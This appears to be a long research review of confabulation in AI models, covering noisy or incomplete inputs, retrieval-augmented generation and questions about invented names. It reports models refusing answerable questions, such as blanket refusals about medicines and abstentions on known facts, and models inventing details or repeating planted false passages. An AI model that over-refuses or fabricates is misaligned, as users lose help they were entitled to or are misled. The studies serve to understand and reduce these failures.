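A network can activate more concepts without making more false statements. "Bank" next to "river" has one likely meaning, but in scrambled text it could have several. A network that represented all of them would activate more concepts because it was less certain, much as a sound observer considers more possibilities when an input weakens. The network would confabulate only if it selected one meaning and stated it.

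The extra concepts may also come from the autoencoder. It learned to describe activations from normal text, and it may need more concepts to describe activations unlike those. If so, its reconstructions should also be worse for scrambled inputs. The appendix reports reconstruction quality only for intact images and text.

In one appendix analysis, Suresh and colleagues directly linked the count to errors by using the number of active concepts in CLIP's sixth layer to predict whether CLIP would mislabel a picture. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled picture, this method would identify the mislabelled one about 65% of the time for intact pictures and 61% for shuffled ones, compared with 50% by chance. The link is real but weak, and CLIP had to choose a label for every picture.

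### Unfaithful summaries of intact articles

In their last experiment, Suresh and colleagues had Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter Google model, summarise 1,006 articles. Another model, built to check summaries against their sources, scored each summary from 0 (faithful) to 1 (unfaithful). One bad summary included Thomas Tuchel, a football manager the article never mentioned, as a midfielder.

A linear model could partly predict a summary's score from the concepts that the article activated in Gemma's eleventh layer. It accounted for 27% of the variation in scores on articles it had not trained on (R² = 0.27). It also predicted whether a score was above or below the median with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions from the eighteenth layer were no better than chance.

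These articles were intact, so the experiment did not reduce the signal. The prediction also used which concepts were active, not how many. Some kinds of article may be harder for Gemma to summarise, and Suresh and colleagues don't compare their prediction with one based on an article's length or subject. The shuffling experiments used different networks, so no single model showed both more concepts in scrambled text and less faithful summaries.

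The researchers also tried to reduce the errors by setting the strengths of ten concepts to zero while Gemma wrote new summaries. These ten, out of 16,384, had contributed most to the prediction. Among the 252 articles with the worst original summaries, the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72.

Some of that drop is probably regression to the mean. Gemma always chose the most probable token, so an unchanged model would have written the same summaries again. But almost any interference with its eleventh layer would have changed the wording, and summaries that average 0.91 on a scale ending at 1 have little room to get worse. For interference that did neither good nor harm, the expected score is roughly:

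new score = overall mean + r × (old score − overall mean)

Here r is the correlation between an article's scores before and after. If the overall mean were 0.40 and r were 0.63, the worst quarter would fall to 0.72 without any real improvement. These two values are invented, but the paper gives no results that would rule them out. Results from suppressing ten random concepts, or for the other three quarters of the articles, would have tested this, but Suresh and colleagues report neither.

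The score also penalises faults other than invention. One summary said only that a boy's story was a reminder to stay positive, leaving out his illness and nearly everything else in the article. Its score improved by 0.74 after the suppression, although the fault in the original was vagueness.

All three networks are small by current standards, and Suresh and colleagues say the findings may not carry over to the largest models. Their experiments show that removing structure from the input changes a network's internal activity, most of all in the middle layers, but they don't show that it leads to more false statements.

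### Translations that leave the source behind

Researchers studied how models respond to damaged inputs well before chatbots became common. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Lee and colleagues inserted one extra word into sentences that a translation system handled well. Some of the new translations were fluent but had nothing to do with the source. Around the same time, Google Translate users found that entering the word "dog" repeatedly, with Maori set as the source language, produced a religious prophecy.

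The repeated "dog" is a low-signal input, but translation systems can also fail when the input has lost almost no information, as when one word is added to a sentence. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, connect failures of this kind to rare training examples that a system has memorised. A memorised translation can go wrong when the sentence changes slightly. They also found that systems could produce translations unrelated to the source even when the sentence was unaltered, and traced this to faulty sentence pairs in the training data.

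### The black banana

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) offer more direct support for the idea that a weaker signal gives the prior more influence. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, they showed a model a picture of a black banana and added random noise in steps. As the noise increased, "black" became a less probable answer and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green". With noisy pictures, models were also more likely to report objects that are common in their training data or that usually appear next to something in the picture.

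They turned this into a remedy, called visual contrastive decoding. The model processes both the clear picture and a noisy copy. For each candidate word it produces a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log-odds of one word over the other. The new score is:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the clear picture − α × logit with the noisy picture

Leng and colleagues set α to 1. Here is the calculation with invented logits for two words:

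| | Yellow | Black | Probability of "black" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 2.0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Noisy picture | 2.0 | 0.0 | 12% |
| After subtraction | 2 × 2.0 − 2.0 = 2.0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0.0 = 3.0 | 73% |

If the noisy copy carries no signal, its log-odds represent the prior, which is −2 for "black" against "yellow". The clear picture adds 1.5, giving −0.5, so "yellow" remains more probable. The subtraction counts the picture's contribution twice, so the log-odds become −2 + 3 = +1, in favour of "black". This helps a model that relies too little on its input, but it would make a well-calibrated one overconfident. To keep the subtraction from promoting absurd words, the method excludes any word less than a tenth as probable as the top word for the clear picture.

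Leng and colleagues tested the remedy with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. On the hardest set, which asks about absent objects that often accompany the ones shown, it raised the accuracy of the model LLaVA-1.5 from 79% to 81%. But the published precision and recall imply that the model's rate of wrongly saying yes about absent objects also rose, from 15% to about 22%. Its accuracy improved because it recognised more of the objects that were there. A second model also made more false reports, while a third model's rate fell from 27% to 20%. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding in general fails to reduce invented objects.

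In the two models that said "yes" more often after the subtraction, noise had probably pushed answers towards "no". People who listened for words in degraded speech also leaned towards answering that there was no word. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on these questions fell as its pictures got noisier, but missing a real object lowers accuracy just as much as inventing an absent one.

### Maths problems with a premise deleted

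Damage to a written question can be much more precise. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one fact from a maths problem so that it no longer had a unique answer. In one original problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, a total of 540 metres. Without the length of a sprint, the total can't be worked out.

They made 582 such problems from a set of school-level questions and 58 from a set of competition questions. For a third set, they attached questions to the wrong stories, for example asking how many pencils someone has after a story about biscuits. The table gives the share of replies that pointed out the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for more information:

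| Model | Wrong story | School problem, one fact missing | Competition problem, one fact missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 93.0% | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.3% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

All four models abstained far more often when the story contained nothing relevant than when it lacked one fact. The sets also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of signal level. But the result fits the idea that a nearly complete input can be riskier than a useless one, because the missing information is harder to notice and the rest of the problem looks routine.

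Models often still answered after noticing the missing fact. In 95.5% of its replies to the school problems, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning expressed doubt that the problem could be solved. The doubt appeared at about the second step on average, but the model usually went on to give an answer. This looks more like a low threshold for answering than a failure to detect the missing fact. Some of the replies that didn't abstain may not have been confabulated, since a model might state an assumption openly and work from it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

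### A clear picture with a part missing

Models also fabricate when the input is clear. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 118 photographs of familiar things and edited out one expected part of each, such as the engines of an aeroplane. They asked ten models, including several leading commercial ones, whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models correctly reported the part in the original photographs 93% to 98% of the time, but correctly said "not visible" for the edited ones only 44% to 75% of the time.

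Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 44.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, 75.4%. But most of Claude's wrong answers were "hard to see". It called a missing part "clearly visible" in 16% of cases, the lowest share of the ten models, compared with 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Qwen 3.5 Flash. Which model did worst therefore depends on whether a hedged false report counts as much as an unhedged one.

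Guo and colleagues then added a simulated report from an object detector that had not found the part. When models received the report after giving a first answer, Qwen 3.5 Plus improved from 48% to 74% correct, but most models improved by less than 10 percentage points. The report also gave a low confidence, which could reasonably suggest that the detector was unreliable. Tools for cropping and adjusting the picture helped little. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail, where the horizontal stabiliser was clearly missing, and concluded that its own crop had cut the stabiliser off.

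When Powers and colleagues conditioned people to hallucinate a tone, a louder tone outweighed the expectation, but here the models followed their expectation even when the picture was clear. Either that expectation is extremely strong, or the picture has too little influence on the answer.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that a model often encodes the correct information but doesn't use it in its answer. Zhou and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters to count things in edited pictures, such as the legs of an ostrich with three legs. Of the 138 pictures it had counted correctly before the edit, it gave the same answer for 131 afterward. Yet in about half the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a separate network trained to read its middle layers assigned most of the probability to the correct number. The familiar number overtook the correct one only in later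 layers.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, report a similar gap between seeing and answering. In one example, a photograph shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, with the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". A model may fill in "volleyball", which the text alone suggests. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 made this kind of error, it still confirmed 93% of the time that the correct thing was in the picture. But the right answer to that check was always yes, and the model scored only 16% on questions where the right answer was no, such as whether the women were playing volleyball, so it may have tended to agree regardless of the picture.

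Guo and colleagues chose their photographs by hand to expose the problem, so their error rates are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary pictures. They also did not blur the edited photographs. Doing so would have shown whether a weaker signal adds to the false reports that expectation already produces.

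## Testing a model with retrieved text that lacks the answer

A retrieved page can be clear and complete but still lack the answer to the user's question. Experiments with such pages seem to contradict each other. In one, a model gave wrong answers more than six times as often with inadequate text as with no text. In another, a model given useless text declined to answer every time.

### How retrieved text reaches the prompt

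Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, joins a search system to a language model. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, describe the usual steps. Developers first cut their documents into passages, in this case 21 million passages of 100 words from Wikipedia. A neural network turns each passage into a list of numbers, and does the same with the user's question. The search system then scores each passage by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results:

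similarity = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The software pastes the passages with the highest scores into the prompt, usually between the instructions and the question.

A high score means a passage and a question are about similar things, but the passage may still lack the answer. For a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse, the system might return a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. Because the system ranks passages against each other, it returns the top few even when none of the 21 million contains the answer, unless the developers have set a minimum score.

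*SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this arrangement, in which the system searches once and then answers, with newer systems in which the model decides when to search and can search again. In all the experiments below, the model received a single batch of text.

### One question under four conditions

To find out what retrieved text does, a researcher can ask the same question with no text, with off-topic text, with text that is on topic but insufficient, and with fluent text that supports a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, uses the question "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" The right answer is Tami Lynn, and a misleading passage names Anne Archer in her place. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the signal is the change in the log probability of the right answer, as in the first section:

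| Retrieved text | Probability of "Tami Lynn" | Signal | A possible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 bits | "Aretha Franklin" |
| A history of Android versions | 10% | 0 bits | "Aretha Franklin" |
| A passage that says only that the singer came from New Orleans | 20% | +1 bit | "Irma Thomas" |
| A passage that names Anne Archer | 1% | −3.3 bits | "Anne Archer" |

The answer "Aretha Franklin" would be a confabulation with or without the Android passage. "Irma Thomas" would be one too, but the text would make it more convincing because she really is a soul singer from New Orleans. "Anne Archer" would be an error but not a confabulation, because the input supports it.

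A model told to use only the text should abstain in the first three cases. In the last case, the text contains no sign of the problem, so the model could catch it only by knowing something else, such as that Anne Archer is a film actress.

### Judging whether text is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. Two of the same researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in a post, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. Their question is which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "404" error for missing web pages its name. A passage that explains what the error means is on topic but insufficient. A passage that tells the story and names CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is sufficient, even though the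 story is apparently a myth. By the same rule, the passage that names Anne Archer is sufficient.

Small details can determine whether a text contains enough information to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is enough.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, marking whether each text was sufficient to answer its question, and then tested ways to automate the labelling. Labels from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Labels based on searching the text for the known right answer matched 81% of the time. The researchers then used Gemini to label about 1,450 questions from three public benchmarks. On Musique, whose questions chain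 together two to four facts, 55% of the texts were insufficient, even though the benchmark itself supplies them.

### From no text to insufficient text

The researchers sorted replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Rashtchian and Juan report that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they appear that inadequate text is worse than none, because they cover different questions. The 10.2% is for all the questions, whereas the 66.1% is only for those whose text was insufficient, and these may be harder. The prompt may also have contributed to the 66.1%. When the researchers supplied text, they told the models to use only the search results and to end with "The answer is:", without offering a way to abstain.

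In a side experiment, the researchers did tell Mistral, a smaller model, to say "I don't know" if it was unsure, both with and without retrieved text. Adding text reduced its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% on Musique and from 60.4% to 44.2% on HotpotQA, another benchmark whose questions often need several facts. These figures combine cases with sufficient and insufficient text, so wrong answers may still have risen where the text was insufficient.

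Larger commercial models also abstained less once they had text. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from abstaining on every question to 18.6%, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 84.1% to 52%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o barely moved, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval is supposed to reduce abstention, since it supplies answers the model didn't have. The results on the 115 hand-labelled examples are more informative, because they separate sufficient from insufficient text without relying on Gemini's labels:

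| Model | Answered, sufficient text | Wrong, sufficient text | Answered, insufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 12.7% | 38.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.2% | 17.5% | 26.9% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 96.8% | 25.4% | 44.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.9% | 3.2% | 46.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.4% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |

All the percentages are shares of the questions asked. Every model answered far fewer questions when the text was insufficient, but a larger share of the answers it did give were wrong. For GPT-4o these two changes nearly cancelled out, so its rate of wrong answers was about the same in both cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate of wrong answers with sufficient text but the second-highest with insufficient text, because 79% of the answers it gave then were wrong. A larger model did not always do better.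 Gemini 1.5 Flash gave about half as many wrong answers on insufficient text as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so small differences between models mean little.

### Answers that the text only suggests

Insufficient text can still help a model answer correctly. On the public benchmarks, the larger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Sometimes they could answer without the text, or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. In other cases, the text supplied one of the facts needed for the answer and the models supplied the rest.

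The same process can also produce convincing inventions. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), Leung, Belbahri and colleagues collected examples from a system they built to resemble those used in industry. Asked which stock exchange listed a company called Retail Emporium, the system answered the New York Stock Exchange. The retrieved passages mentioned New York but not a listing. For another company, the passages covered 2018 but not its fundraising, and the system replied that the company had raised no money that December. In a third case, the system calculated a company's liabilities as $85 million by adding and subtracting figures for an acquisition, a financing round and other events, though these figures were not enough to determine the total.

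In each case the model based its made-up answer partly on the retrieved text. Someone checking the stock exchange answer would find New York in the sources and might stop checking there.

### Selective answering

A system could avoid such answers by abstaining whenever the text is insufficient, but it would also lose the right answers that models give in that situation. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own rating of its confidence. They fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict whether an answer would be wrong:

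log-odds of a wrong answer = a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency

Sufficiency is 1 or 0, and the fitting procedure sets a, b and c. To keep costs down, the researchers took the sufficiency labels from a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The system withholds an answer if the predicted risk is above a threshold. A hospital could set the threshold low and accept many abstentions, while a brainstorming tool could set it high.

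The researchers measured the share of right answers among the questions the system still answered, and compared it with the share when using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the sufficiency label raised that share by more than 10 percentage points for Gemma when the system answered only its safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gain was more than 5 points when the system answered about 70% of questions, or roughly 3 or 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions asked. For Gemma on Musique, the fitted value of c was zero and the label made no difference. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so there were few right answers to separate from the wrong ones.

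Retraining the model worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral on 2,000 examples, after changing the answer in 400 of them to "I don't know". It then abstained on only 1% to 2% of Musique questions, down from 11.8% before training. The effect of the 1,600 examples that still had ordinary answers may have outweighed that of the 400 meant to train it to abstain.

A sufficiency label can't protect against a false passage. It would count the passage about Anne Archer in favour of answering.

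### Missing answers and planted ones

Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, compares insufficient text directly with misleading text. Setiawan took 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and gave three small models five passages for each. In the "missing" condition, the search system had ranked all five passages highly, but none contained the answer. In the "misleading" condition, a program had replaced the correct answer in one passage with a wrong answer of the same type. The other four passages lacked the answer, so nothing contradicted the false one. The program could make a clean replacement for 532 of the questions.

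The models had to fill in a form whose first field was either "answer" or "abstain". Setiawan ran each question both with and without an explicit instruction to abstain if the text did not contain enough information. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered:

| Model and questions | Missing, no instruction | Missing, instruction | Misleading, no instruction | Misleading, instruction |
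|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, Natural Questions | 26.7% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 43.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 3.0% | 0% | 30.9% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1, Natural Questions | 3.0% | 0% | 82.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1, HotpotQA | 3.6% | 0.9% | 47.0% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5, Natural Questions | 0% | 0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 0.6% | 0% | 27.9% | 19.4% |

With the instruction, the models almost never answered when the answer was missing, but they answered up to three quarters of the questions when a passage contained a wrong one. Asking them to reason about the evidence first lowered the average answer rate on misleading text only from 41.6% to 37.8%.

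Setiawan counts every answer to misleading text as a failure, including the few right ones. But under the abstention instruction, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name or number, so they were not confabulations. Another 3% were right, and about a third matched neither the planted answer nor the right one. That third came from roughly 12% of all the misleading prompts, whereas the models answered only about 0.3% of the same questions when the answer was missing. So a false passage may lead models to invent some answers and copy others. Some of that third may still be shortened copies, since the scoring would not match "Archer" to "Anne Archer".

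The models did much better on HotpotQA, possibly because a replacement there can break the link between two facts. Some replacements were also absurd. In one, the Republic of Indonesia's opponent became the Samuel Adams Brewery, and in another a television programme aired on the Pakistan Navy. Setiawan checked 200 replacements by hand and judged 13% of them broken. Leaving those out slightly increased the average answer rate.

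Keeping an answer only when it matched the model's answer without any text cut the answer rate on misleading text to 13.3%. But it also discarded about half of the models' correct answers from good passages. Some false answers survived because the planted answer matched the model's memory.

### Off-topic text and total abstention

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on questions about famous people and places. When given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs. When given no text and told to use its own knowledge, it answered every time and was right in 83.7% of runs, so it had refused many questions it could have answered.

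The 147 runs covered only 37 different questions, so they are weaker evidence than 147 different questions would be. If the questions are a fair sample, a model that answered none of the 37 could still have an underlying answer rate of up to about 8%.

Fasolino had told the model to answer "ONLY" from the text and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". Even with normally retrieved text, where accuracy was 77.6%, this instruction also made the model miss some questions it could answer without text. For example, it correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team when given no text, but replied that it didn't have enough information when the retrieved passages didn't address the question.

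Fasolino also altered relevant passages, for instance by moving the Eiffel Tower to Madrid:

| Passages altered | Right answers lost | Replies that repeat the false content | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The first column of results counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered text. The losses rose steadily, but many of them were abstentions rather than false answers. Repetition of the false content peaked at two altered passages, then fell as the model abstained more. Some abstentions still repeated the false content, and they made up 57.6% of the replies that did.

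### Why the results differ

Fasolino and Setiawan both used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in the same compressed version. Together their results fill in all four conditions for one model:

| Retrieved text | Share of questions answered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, of which 16.3% wrong | Fasolino |
| Off-topic | 0% | Fasolino |
| On topic, answer missing | 0% to 0.9% | Setiawan |
| Misleading | 27.9% to 74.3% | Setiawan |

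Llama gave more wrong answers with no text than with off-topic text, while Gemma gave more with insufficient text than with no text. These results do not conflict. The two studies used different questions, and only the first row comes from a prompt that instructed the model to use its own knowledge.

Instructions probably account for much of that reversal. Fasolino invited Llama to answer without text and told it to abstain if the text wasn't enough, while Joren and colleagues required a final answer whenever they supplied text. But an explicit instruction to abstain can't be the whole explanation, because in five of Setiawan's six comparisons, models that weren't given one still rarely answered when the answer was missing. Listing "abstain" as a choice on the form may have been enough. The form also mattered for MedGemma, which stopped abstaining on black pictures of retinas when the abstain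 option moved up the list.

The relevance of the text may matter just as much. Setiawan removed the whole passages that had contained the answer, whereas an insufficient text in Musique may contain every fact in a chain except one. That makes it similar to the maths problems with one missing fact, which models tried to solve far more often than problems attached to the wrong story. The most useful next experiment would put Joren and colleagues' insufficient texts into Setiawan's form. The models would keep answering if the near-complete text is responsible and abstain if the instructions and the form are.

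Differences between models are harder to assess because each study used its own questions and prompts. The results also don't cover current leading models, since Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024 and the two 2026 studies used small ones.

### When random documents seemed to help

Cuconasu and colleagues compared the effects of related and random passages by adding them to a passage that contained the answer. Meta's Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly from that passage alone. With ten related passages that lacked the answer placed before it, accuracy fell to 37.2%. With ten random passages instead, accuracy was 55.8%, and with fourteen it rose to 58.6%. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four random passages. When the researchers added random text to ordinary search results, accuracy rose by up to 35% in relative terms, and even strings of random words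 helped.

In one example, a model had to say who owned the Millennium Falcon, a spaceship in *Star Wars*, before Han Solo. The passage with the answer said that Han Solo won the ship from Lando Calrissian. The model answered "Han Solo" when it had only that passage, and again when two related passages came first. When two unrelated passages came first instead, one about a novelist and one about Android, it answered "Lando Calrissian".

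*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans et al., 2026) reproduced these results and traced the benefit of random text largely to the experimental setup. The original prompt asked for at most five tokens, and the software cut every reply off at fifteen. With only the right passage, the newer Llama 3 scored 14.6%, mostly because it filled the answer space with underscores and a copy of the length instruction. Adding twelve random passages raised its score to 68.7% by making that behaviour rarer. With a clearer prompt and a 100-token limit, five models scored between 81% and 87% with the right passage alone. Adding fourteen random passages then lowered every score, by no more than 2.6 percentage points. Under a differently worded prompt, one model still gained about 2 points from random passages.

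The experiment with related passages was not repeated under the better conditions. The original setup still allows a fair comparison between ten related passages and ten random ones, since both prompts had the same format and similar length. The 19-point gap suggests that the passages' relevance lowered accuracy. But these experiments measured only accuracy, so an unnecessary abstention counted the same as an invented answer.

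### Too little signal, or text that looks like signal

How closely the text resembles a real source of the answer is a better guide to these results than how much signal it carries. Llama 3.1 gave no answers at all when the text was off-topic and carried no signal. Insufficient text, which carries a little, led to wrong answer rates from almost zero to 66%. A passage about the wrong subject is easy to dismiss, but one about the right company that mentions New York can seem to answer a question about stock exchanges. Setiawan cites a study of science questions by Bingbing Wen and colleagues, which similarly found that replacing the right text with irrelevant material sometimes made models better at abstaining.

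Misleading text is dangerous for a different reason. The models that repeated a planted name took it from the input, whereas people in a featureless room seem to fill a gap from their expectations. In terms of predictive coding, the models' behavior resembles giving an input too much precision, but high precision may have been reasonable here. The models could answer only 12% of the questions from memory, so they rarely had grounds to doubt the text, and Setiawan had told them to use nothing else. A careful person with the same five passages and no other knowledge might also have answered "Anne Archer".

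Too little signal can cause confabulation on its own, as the invented stock exchange and the $85 million in liabilities show. Repeated searching could reduce this, because a model that notices a missing fact can look for it. But a model that has read that Anne Archer sang the song would have no obvious reason to search again.

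## Testing a model on names and facts it never learned

The easiest way to test a model on something it never learned is to ask it about something made up, such as a nonexistent species. Any specific detail it gives about the species must be unsupported, as when a model describes a missing image, so the tester needs no list of right answers.

Real but obscure names make a test harder to score. The tester needs the right answers, and usually can't check the training data to tell whether the model invented a wrong answer or learned it from a web page. Abstaining isn't always the best reply, since the model may have learned the answer. These names also make the test harder for the model, because it can recognize an obscure name without having learned any facts about it.

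### Species, bookshops and medicines that don't exist

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, made up names in two ways. They recombined words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to produce 8,000 new ones, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked these against databases of real names. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. Models often recognised their own inventions as fictional, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The researchers checked these names with a web search.

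They then asked 13 models for information about each name. Another model judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and its judgments matched those of human graders about 95% of the time. The table gives the share of replies that did so for seven of the models:

| Model | Recombined species and medicines | Invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5% | 2.3% |
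| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 18.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0% | 20.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7% | 78.0% |

All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often. One likely reason is that each part of a recombined name is real and so appeared in the training data. Acceptance also varied by subject. GPT-4o accepted 91% of the recombined bacteria but only 22% of the medicines. The Gemma models scored 0% on medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or not. Without medicines, the first figure for Gemma 2 27B would be about 81%.

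A model can accept a name without confabulating. A model that replies that Storyhouse is a bookstore in Hong Kong has only repeated the question, but if it adds that the shop has a unique collection of novels, it has made something up. Some replies also included a warning. A Claude model described the nonexistent *Koponeniella brandegeei* as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide.

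### Asking whether something exists

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, built a larger set of 62,411 terms and names from pieces of real ones, including "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Delta Air train crash". They kept only phrases that never appeared in a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text. Some of their questions asked whether the thing existed, while others took its existence for granted. These are the shares of replies about invented technical terms that gave information without enough caution:

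| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where did it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never said an invented term was real when asked whether it existed, but it explained more than a third of such terms when asked what they meant. So it often defined terms that it could identify as doubtful. Questions that presume a thing exists may encourage fabrication, just as the line "Number of attachments: 1" made models more likely to describe a picture in the missing-image tests. The type of question made little difference for invented events and titles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated in about 29% of replies to both kinds.

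The figures for meaning may be too high, because some of the invented terms are easy to interpret. Levamisole is a real drug, so a model can reasonably take "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by levamisole. The grader accepted such an interpretation only if the model presented it as a guess.

The figures also undercount fabrication. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false claims in 11. Qwen 3, for example, wrote that no Delta Air train crash seemed to be on record, then described a train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017.

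Models also fabricate answers to coding requests that contain invented names. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that nobody could fulfil, many because they relied on something fictional. Of the replies that went wrong, 66% were confident fabrications. When the fictional thing had a plausible name, 18% of the bad replies contained real code with the fictional name attached. A programmer who ran such code might see it work and conclude that the named thing existed.

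### How a model recognises a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of name recognition inside small Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got none right, and they discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into concepts, to look for concepts active almost exclusively on known or on unknown names.

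The smallest Gemma model had one concept that was active on names the model had learned, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another that was active on names it hadn't, such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". Both worked for all four types of name. To test whether these concepts affect behaviour, the researchers added the direction of one of them to the model's activations at the name and at the end of the question.

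Adding the unknown-name concept made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name concept made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to answer about, but reduced refusals only slightly over all 100 questions. Refusals fell much more when the researchers altered the weights so that the model could no longer represent the unknown-name concept. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

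The same concepts influence how well a model retrieves facts. Some attention heads carry facts from a name to the place where the model writes its answer, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name concept made them attend less to known names too.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, so the model had learned to distinguish known names from unknown ones through pretraining alone. Post-training then seems to have linked that distinction to declining to answer.

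### The default to decline

Anthropic researchers found a more detailed version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025). They gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of". Without the usual chat format, the model continued with "Pickleball". In a chat, its reply to the same question contained an apology and a statement that it had no definitive record of a sports figure by that name.

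The chat format itself activates a group of concepts for being unable to answer, and any name tends to activate concepts for unfamiliar names, so the model leans towards declining by default. A name like Michael Jordan activates concepts for known people and known answers, which suppress the concepts for declining. The name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model apologizes that it can't answer.

The researchers tested this by changing the activity directly. When they strengthened the known-answer concepts in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those concepts in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word like "Underspecified".

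This account is incomplete. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name concepts was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be far stronger than normal activity. Ferrando and colleagues also had to add a direction about twice as long as the activations themselves. Changes of that size show that a concept can control the answer, but not how much it normally contributes.

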